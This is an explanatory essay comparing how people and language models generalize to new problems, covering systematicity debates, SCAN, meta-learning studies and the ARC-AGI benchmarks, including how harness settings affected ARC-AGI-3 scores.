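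The scores also suggest that the mistakes come from a method that is unreliable in certain situations, rather than from a missing one. Astra got 97.8% of its answers right on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would pass about 70% of the groups (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%, so its mistakes cluster in a small number of groups. Even in those groups, it must be right at least about 70% of the time on average, because only 2.2% of all its answers are wrong. And when the top five models needed just one success in four tries, they solved every group.

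In other tests, models' errors are more consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked each model every question from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, five times. When the leading models missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer every time. Taking GPT-5's most common answer out of five corrected only 18 of 1,037 questions. Small models gave five identical answers on just 35% to 45% of questions, and taking their most common answer raised their scores by 4 to 5 points. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions with built-in traps, includes three that none of eight Claude and GPT models ever answered correctly. A model that repeats an error may have learned the wrong rule, but it could equally be misreading the question the same way each time.

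Researchers can check whether a model has learned a general rule by training it on short problems and testing it on longer ones. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using computer-generated problems so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in pretraining. One set contained arithmetic word problems that take 1 to 18 steps to solve, and the models trained only on those with up to five. Accuracy was always lower on the longer problems, which the researchers take as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules.

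After reinforcement learning, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters solved 98% of five-step problems and 94% of ten-step ones. That is close to the roughly 96% expected on ten-step problems if it had the same small chance of a slip at every step. A version with 1 billion parameters solved 90% of five-step problems but only 60% of ten-step ones, well below the roughly 81% expected on the same assumption. The larger model therefore seems to have learned something close to a general rule that it applies slightly unreliably, while whatever the smaller one learned partly failed on longer problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions was less successful, and on some types of problem it left models worse at the longer versions than they had been before fine-tuning. All the models in the study were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's best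 models.

### People fail on variants too

"All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." Many people accept this argument, but it is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

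Changing the subject of an argument doesn't affect its logic, but it shifted people's answers by up to 61 points. That is poor robustness by the standard *GSM-Symbolic* applied to models. Believing plausible conclusions is often sensible in daily life, but in a test of logic it is a shortcut that avoids checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

People also make mistakes when the changes are smaller. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday cause-and-effect problems so that the correct answer also changed. People and 46 open language models often failed in similar ways. In one problem, the correct answer was that the soup would get colder, but people and models tended to give a different answer.

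To check whether those mistakes came from inattention, the study had participants answer the same questions twice. The odds of a wrong answer on the second attempt were about 3.8 times as high when the first answer was wrong as when it was right. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60. Inattention alone would produce little consistency, so many of the errors must come from how people understood the problem. But the correlation is well short of perfect, so inattention could still explain many of the others.

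An older comparison, *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), found something similar. Volunteers answered questions written for language models and fell for some of the trick questions. Their wrong answers were often the same as the models' or very close, even on questions that weren't designed to mislead. The volunteers had no incentive to try hard, so they may have done worse than they could have.

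None of this shows that people and the best models are equally reliable. A person who misjudges the argument about roses can usually see the mistake once someone mentions the dogs, and hardly anyone would subtract the small kiwis. But the human advantage on reworded questions is much less certain than a collection of embarrassing model errors suggests, because nobody collects people's errors as carefully.

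### When people and models simply disagree

Most of these tests have an answer key. In *COGGYM*, published in September, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared models' answers with people's. They converted 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers into a standard form and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover everyday judgments, such as how objects will move or what somebody is thinking. Many have no objectively right answer. For example, an experiment might ask who is more to blame when two people cause an accident together.

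For each experiment, Wu and colleagues averaged the human answers and the model's answers to each question, then calculated the squared correlation, R², between the two sets of averages. An R² of 1 would mean that the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with people's. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on pictures and 0.43 on video, while comparing one half of the people with the other half gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger and newer models agree with people more, but this agreement has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding.

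One experiment is a version of the number game, in which people guess a hidden concept from example numbers. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people said 41 was likely to fit too, compared with 100% of model runs. The models' answers were probably based on all three examples being odd. People may have thought of a range that ends before 41, or paid attention to something else.

Neither answer is clearly wrong. Suppose the game uses the numbers from 1 to 100 and picks its examples at random. If the concept is "odd numbers", there are 50 to choose from, so the chance of these three examples in this order is (1/50)³. If the concept is "numbers from 15 to 39", there are 25 to choose from, so the chance is (1/25)³, which is eight times as high. If these are the only two possibilities, 41 is likely only if "odd numbers" seemed more than eight times as plausible as that range before the examples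 were given. That may well be reasonable, since there are thousands of possible ranges and only one set of odd numbers.

The models' unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per question and found that its answers hardly varied, so the ten runs are closer to one answer than to ten independent ones. Many models also learn from much the same text.

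So the number game shows that people and language models have different priors, and which is better depends on who chose the concept. If a computer picked a simple mathematical property at random, the models' guess could easily be more accurate. If a person picked the concept, a learner who shares people's sense of what is natural has an advantage. Much of what people ask of language models is like the second case, because someone who gives three examples of what they want relies on the model to continue the pattern as a person would.

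## Can neural networks recombine known parts as people do?

A cook who has just learned what "blanch" means can follow "blanch the beans twice" or "don't blanch anything until Omar gets back" without having heard either instruction before. This is compositional generalization, the ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts. Systematic generalization is a stricter version, in which a rule that works for some parts works for all parts of the same kind. A cook who could follow "boil twice" and "fry twice" but not "blanch twice" would lack this ability. Adults rarely have such gaps, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks have them.

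### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks can't explain people's ability to recombine known parts. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". If people learned English by memorizing a phrase book, such gaps would be common, because someone could memorize one sentence without the other. Speakers understand both because they build them from the same words with the same rule. Thoughts must have parts too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

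A network learns from the statistics of its training data, so it could learn one of the two sentences without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind works by applying rules to symbols. A network could carry out those rules, but describing the mind as a network wouldn't explain why anyone who has one of these abilities also has the other.

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) replied that if this argument ruled out networks in general, it would also rule out networks that carry out a symbol system's rules, which Fodor and Pylyshyn accept. Chalmers thinks their mistake comes from their example, a network with one unit for each concept. Such a network switches on the same units for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so it can't tell them apart. In most networks, a concept is a pattern across many units, and the pattern for John can change with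 John's role in the sentence.

Chalmers also tested this. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into patterns across 13 units. A second learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for the passive one, "Michael is loved by John", without unpacking it into words. After training on 75 of the 125 possible sentences, the second network got all the other 50 right.

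Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already objected to models of this kind. They argued that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why minds always are. Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. Defenders of networks still needed to explain how normal development reliably produces a systematic network, and in 1993 nobody had done so. Chalmers's network had also trained on 60% of all possible sentences, and he acknowledged that people need far fewer.

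### Teaching a network to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. The verbs are walk, run, look, jump and turn. "Jump left" means to turn left and jump, "jump opposite left" means to turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means to turn left and jump four times over. The grammar allows 34 such phrases. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102, and "and" or "after" can join any two of those:

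102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands

Lake and Baroni trained many versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

| Test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands, after training on the rest | 99.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
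| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on those that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

In the random test, one network scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. In the "jump" test, the networks trained on "jump" alone and every command without the word, then failed on almost all of the roughly 7,700 other commands containing "jump". The "turn left" test was much easier because many other commands, such as "walk left", include turning left, so the training data already showed how that action combines with others.

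Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" test may be too hard, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". They then added combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 combinations added, the best network scored 38.3% on the rest, rising to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network could therefore learn to use the new verb, but it needed far more examples than a learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" would.

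Even a network that did well on "turn left" made a mistake that is hard to imagine a person making. It correctly followed "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

In a small translation experiment, a network was trained on "I am daxy" and its French translation 1,000 times, but correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions. Lake and Baroni suggest that networks need so much data partly because they must be trained on a word in many combinations before they can use it in new ones. If so, better generalization would be a cause of people's sample efficiency, rather than a separate advantage.

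*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced a fairer version, in which the network is trained on other commands containing "jump", "around" and "right", but never on "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), recurrent networks still didn't learn the rules, while convolutional networks did better but made unsystematic errors. The network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), which processes word order and word meaning separately, did much better on "jump" than other recurrent networks.

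### People learning an invented language

The claim that people would find all this easy rested mostly on thought experiments until Lake, Linzen and Baroni tested 30 people online in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019). Participants learned made-up words and answered with rows of colored circles. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, "blicket" puts the second circle between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it. So "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. One color word appeared only by itself during study, as "jump" did in SCAN.

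People saw two examples of each rule and got 84.3% of new instructions right, or 72.0% counting those who failed the attention checks. They got 76.0% right when they had to combine rules, and 72.5% when the instruction was also longer than any they had studied. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 study examples never got more than 2.5% right.

This comparison mostly measures prior knowledge. The networks started from random parameters, while the people had spoken a language for decades. People's mistakes also suggest that they brought expectations to the task. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, they gave each word exactly one circle. In 23.3% of the wrong answers to instructions with "kiki", they kept the original order instead of swapping it. Both habits are sensible in a real language, where most words mean something and earlier words often describe earlier events.

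### Sentences that people can't follow

People's ability to recombine known parts has limits too. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is grammatical, but few listeners could work out that the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who championed neural networks, used this sentence to argue that unlimited recombination isn't essential to how people think.

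Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the listener knows the rule but runs out of memory. A sentence with as many clauses as the nested one can still be easy if the listener can deal with each clause in turn, as in the rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. In the nested sentence, the listener has to hold the man and the boy in working memory while waiting for their verbs. People also do better on hard sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which wouldn't help if they didn't know the rule.

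We can make the same allowance for networks by removing one source of difficulty and seeing whether the mistakes disappear. In the SCAN length test, Lake and Baroni told the best network how many actions the answer should have. Its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so many of its mistakes came from not knowing when to stop. In a similar test with people, Lake and colleagues left the study examples on the screen so that participants didn't have to remember them. Participants still got about a quarter of the combined instructions wrong, so forgetting the examples can't explain those errors.

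### Practicing recombination

If people do well because they have had years of practice, a network might do well after practice too. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. The training goes as follows:

1. A program invents a small language at random. Four words stand for colors, and three have rules for repeating or rearranging what is next to them.
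2. The program uses the language to write up to 14 study examples and 10 new instructions, called queries.
3. The network receives one query and all the study examples as a single input, and outputs a row of circles.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the desired answer more likely.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which "dax" may mean something else.

The network went through 100,000 of these exercises 50 times. Because the meaning of "dax" kept changing, the network couldn't just memorize that it meant red and had to learn to work out meanings from the study examples. Lake and Baroni sometimes replaced the correct answer in training with a typical human mistake, about as often as people made it. They then kept the network's parameters fixed and tested it on the language that people had learned, which was not in the training exercises. The network was a transformer,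 the design behind today's language models, but had only 1.4 million parameters.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that give each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with the swapping word that keep the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similar accuracy is unsurprising, since the network was trained to imitate people's error rate. More impressively, the most systematic of ten training runs produced a network whose first-choice answers were all correct. Instructions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the network, with a correlation of 0.79, though there were only ten instructions.

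The method also worked on the "jump" commands in SCAN. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of them wrong, while one trained on exercises that kept switching the words' meanings got 0.22% wrong. But the second transformer got every command wrong on the length test.

### The objection that it learns only what it practiced

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a version of the network that had trained only on correct answers, and that Lake and Baroni had found perfectly systematic. During training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word meaning "repeat three times", but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which only requires leaving the circle alone. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without any rules that produce four circles,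 it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times.

The network was also unreliable in the language it had seemed to master. Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote 100 random new instructions and tried each with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one instruction, it was right for 62% of assignments when green was the color it had seen only by itself, but for 16% when that color was yellow. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, in case their order was the problem. Shuffling raised the overall accuracy on that instruction from 46% to 64%, but the order shouldn't matter at all.

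They didn't give people these instructions, and people would surely get some wrong. But someone who can learn "repeat three times" from two examples could probably also learn "repeat once".

Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged much of this in 2023, when they wrote that their method works if a new language resembles the practice languages but doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalization the network hasn't practiced. They answer that people need practice too. Children aren't born able to combine instructions as adults do, and they get better at learning words as they grow. People also study for years before they can recombine the parts of mathematics, logic or a programming language. But they don't claim that children practice on thousands of artificial grammars.

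This is a reasonable defense of the idea that systematicity can be learned, but people still transfer what they have learned much further than the network does. People's experience with ordinary language helped them with nonsense words and colored circles, while the network's practice with those words and circles didn't help it count to nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that GPT-4, which was trained on an enormous variety of text, scored only 58% on the task. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

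Their other objection is philosophical. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They wanted to know why every mind does, and a good test score doesn't explain that. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) similarly criticizes Lake and Baroni for testing behavior instead of examining how the network represents the parts. We can judge whether people or networks generalize better from behavior alone, but knowing how a network reaches its answers can help us predict which new cases it will get right.

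### When do networks develop something like symbols?

Suppose you see "fig tin tin" and have to complete "cup hat". The answer is "hat", because the third word repeats the second. After "fig tin fig", the answer would be "cup". In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on puzzles like this, with arbitrary tokens in place of words. A network could solve them by learning facts about particular tokens, or by representing the third word's role ("same as the first" or "same as the second"), which works like a symbol in algebra because it can stand for any word.

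To find out which one a network used, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity at the third word under each rule. They then added the difference between the two averages to the network's activity while it worked on a puzzle, without changing the puzzle. If the network relies on a representation of the role, it should give the answer that the other rule requires. They call the share of puzzles on which this happens the flip rate.

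The flip rate rose sharply with the variety of the training data. It was 0% for networks trained with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised it from 5% to 95%. Some networks with a low flip rate still solved ordinary test puzzles, so solving those puzzles wasn't evidence of which method a network had learned.

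Li and Webb also built a shortcut into the data. During training, some tokens appeared only as the first word of a pattern and others only as the second, and at test time the roles were reversed. When every token had a fixed role, networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed the reversed test, while those with a much larger vocabulary passed it. One explanation is that memorizing the roles of 10,000 tokens is harder than learning the rule. The added variety made networks less likely to rely on the shortcut, whereas with the cow and camel pictures, more data from the same source made them more likely to do so.

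The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed important for handling symbols, and then replaced it with a simple network that has no special mechanism for relating one word to another. The simple network also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps. This provides a small part of the account of development that Chalmers wanted. If very different networks all become systematic when their training is varied enough, then minds might be systematic because of their experience rather than because they were built to handle symbols.

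However, the puzzles are tiny compared with language, and the test changed the tokens but not the rules. A network that applies a known rule to any token may still fail on a new rule, as Lake and Baroni's network did. Li and Webb say that earlier work found three related mechanisms in large pretrained language models: one identifies the roles, and two apply the rule to new words. Their own networks developed only the one that identifies roles, and applied the rule in another way.

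### Distance from the training data

Nobody outside the companies that build large language models knows exactly what the models were trained on, so it is hard to say how new a problem is to them. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this by listing every problem in a small domain. Their models are given 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden formula, such as sin(x) + x × x, and have to write a formula that gives the same results. There are about 7 million distinct formulas with up to six operations. Voigt and colleagues measured how much any two differ in structure (how the operations fit together) and in behavior (the shape of the graph).

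They first trained models on formulas near the middle of the range and tested them on formulas farther out. When the new formulas had unfamiliar structures, the share solved on the first try fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. When the formulas' graphs had unfamiliar shapes, the share stayed at 13.1%. The models could therefore use familiar structures to produce graphs with unfamiliar shapes, but they had trouble with unfamiliar structures.

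In another test, the training formulas varied widely in structure or in graph shape, but not both, and the test formulas came from a different mix. On average, the formulas the models solved were closer to their nearest training example than the formulas they failed on. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work more by approximate recall than by building solutions from basic parts.

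That seems only partly right. Approximate recall doesn't easily explain why unfamiliar graph shapes didn't lower the models' accuracy. Formulas with unusual structures may also be harder for other reasons, for example because some are longer. The models were small, with at most eight layers, and had to write the answer without intermediate reasoning. With ten tries, they solved 30.5% of the formulas with unfamiliar structures, so a system that can generate and check many candidates would score considerably better.

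Variety in training helped with unfamiliar problems here too, but it lowered scores on familiar ones. Models trained on formulas that varied in both structure and behavior solved about 19% of every test set. Models trained to cover as many graph shapes as possible solved 30.5% of problems similar to their training data but only about 10% of the others. Larger models did better, but the gap on unfamiliar structures didn't close.

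Voigt and colleagues didn't test people. People can also miss a solution they know when a new problem looks different, as the tumor puzzle showed.

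## What do the ARC puzzles and games show about learning something new?

Researchers can invent unfamiliar problems and keep them secret, instead of listing every problem in a small domain as Voigt and colleagues did. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. The tasks need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. For years machines did badly on these tasks, which made them some of the best evidence that people are better at learning something new. By November 2026, the best model scored above 95% on all three benchmarks.

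### Puzzles on a grid

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, use colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a picture before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes a puzzle in which the change is to draw a diagonal line from an object to the edge of the grid. Suppose one pair has a red square with a red line running up and to the right, and another has a blue square with a blue line. Given a green square, the solver should draw a green line from it to the edge. If both example lines happen to be six cells long, the rule "draw six cells" fits them just as well, so the solver needs some sense of which rule is more natural.

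ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. People spend an average of about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set. As of December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had tested on ARC-AGI-2 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Some evidence supports ARC Prize's suspicion that models had trained on similar puzzles. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC's files use 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this code, but the model still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta in its reasoning. Its training almost certainly included a lot of ARC data, though not necessarily the test puzzles, which are private.

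### Right grid, wrong idea

A model can also fill in the correct grid without finding the rule the designer intended. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* therefore groups puzzles by concept, such as inside and outside, so that a solver has to apply the same idea in several settings.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) used these puzzles to test OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was correct and intended, correct but unintended, or wrong. When the grids came as text, the models' best results were about as accurate as people's, but their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did. For instance, a model might explain which numbers to replace in each row, while a person would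 say that the line runs to the edge. The model's rule could easily fail on a larger grid.

The models solved far fewer puzzles when the grids were shown as pictures. But they often described the intended rule and then applied it badly, so their accuracy understated their ability to find rules. The stated rules are imperfect evidence, since a model may not have used the rule it wrote down. The comparison with people is less exact because an earlier experiment collected people's rules only for puzzles they solved. The models are more than a year old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

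### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, one key turns a container, another applies paint, and the container's direction determines which side gets the new color. The player wins by recreating a pattern shown in the top left corner. Later levels in a game add new rules and combine them with earlier ones.

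The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable pictures such as keys, so the games lack many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues hid from their players. They also compared the games with one another, treating two as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)², up to 115%

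Later levels count more. Suppose an AI plays a five-level game like this:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 27%

The AI finished four of the five levels but scored only 27%, because squaring sharply lowers the score when actions are wasted. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15 or 67%, so a player can't make up for an unfinished level by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

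The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game. A model can reason without limit between moves, so the score measures how much experience it needs, not how much computation it uses. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore partly a test of sample efficiency on games the player shouldn't have seen before.

### Which people set the standard?

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played the games at a testing center in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and no practice. Usually 10 to 15 people tried each public game.

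The human baseline for a level was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made that number impossible to match. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player's number and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level wouldn't keep an otherwise efficient player below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

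The median covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only 2 of 12 players finished sp80, while all 10 finished r11l. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person achieves, even though ordinary people set the baseline.

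Counting actions may also make people look less efficient than they could be. Testers earned $5 for each game they won and had about 20 minutes per game, so they had a reason to hurry but little reason to save actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working out what it will do.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize has tested models with two kinds of harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, while a provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's own company offers. All of these scores are for private games. Those for the provider adapter and the standard harness since September come from ARC Prize's tests and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

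| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models using the provider adapter did so in less than two months.

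ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines the May failures using 160 recorded attempts. Most often, a model identified what a key did but not why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had found that another applied paint. It never combined the two actions to recreate the pattern, and it scored zero.

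Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. People made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that a princess was the goal. GPT-5.5's mistake suggests that it had plenty of prior knowledge but couldn't tell when to stop relying on it.

The third problem was winning a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. That assumption didn't work on the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus never recovered.

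ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes very different behavior in September. Astra wrote itself short notes on where objects were, what the controls did and what to do next. In a game with parts that can grow and shrink, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two parts. Only 4 of 11 people had finished that game. In another game, Astra noted the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

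ARC Prize picked these notes because they were striking, and they don't prove that note-taking caused the success. Other models wrote similar notes, though less precise ones. The scores are better evidence that Astra understood the games. A player who misunderstands a game can get lucky and pass one easy level, as Opus did, but is unlikely to pass nearly every level of 55 games that way.

Astra also did this with little trial and error. At its highest reasoning setting and with the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because a model that eventually solved a game might still need much more exploration.

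It is much more expensive, however. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus for winning.

### What the model can remember

In July, OpenAI's researchers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple games despite having solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 pictures at once.

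OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Compaction replaces a conversation that gets too long with a summary, instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%, so the gap between this model and an ordinary person was already much smaller in July than you would think from its official score of 7.8%.

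The 38.3% isn't comparable to Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, because OpenAI used the easier public games and Opus's score came from private ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the two scores side by side.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses, since their designers may have done part of the learning themselves. Before the launch, researchers built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game that the researchers hadn't seen, but stayed at 0% on another game. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with a harness that includes instructions for building a model of the game in code.

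In response to OpenAI, Chollet allowed general settings that any customer can use but ruled out anything built for the benchmark. He accepted that companies would then be tested under somewhat different conditions, as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

The choice mattered even more for GPT-6 Astra. With reasoning off, it scored 96.7% using the provider adapter and 35.2% without it. A model that isn't reasoning has little private reasoning to keep, so most of the difference probably comes from how the adapter handles long records.

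The provider adapter allows a fairer comparison between a model and a person than the standard harness does. People playing a game remember what they were trying to do a moment ago. The standard harness is more like making a player forget everything after each move except some notes and a list of recent moves, and a person would probably do much worse under those conditions too. The adapter doesn't exactly match the human testers' conditions, since they had no written record to look back at. But it is closer than a harness that lets the model write and run programs, which the testers couldn't do.

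The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra's score used the adapter. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge gain in two months, but much of the apparent jump to 99.9% came from letting the model remember.

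### How much does a perfect score prove?

Astra can't have got its score by memorizing the public games. ARC Prize tested it on 55 semi-private games, which were harder and mostly used different rules. "Semi-private" means outside companies' systems process the games during testing, so there is a small risk of a leak. Results on public games deserve less trust. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after those games and might recognize them even without the games' names.

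Training on similar games is harder to rule out. A company could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model on them, much as developers seem to have done with the grid puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened with Astra. If it did, the result would still show transfer to new games, but that transfer would be closer to the near transfer that models had already shown in mathematics and programming. The people tested may also have played many video games, so the comparison would still be fair if Astra had some practice with games in general, but not if it had trained on thousands of games designed to resemble ARC-AGI-3.

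Even a very high score on one set of unfamiliar tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a small model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ability to solve the grid puzzles in the first two benchmarks was not enough for the games in the third, which also require exploring and remembering. However, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% on the games within about ten weeks, so high scores there don't depend on one company's methods.

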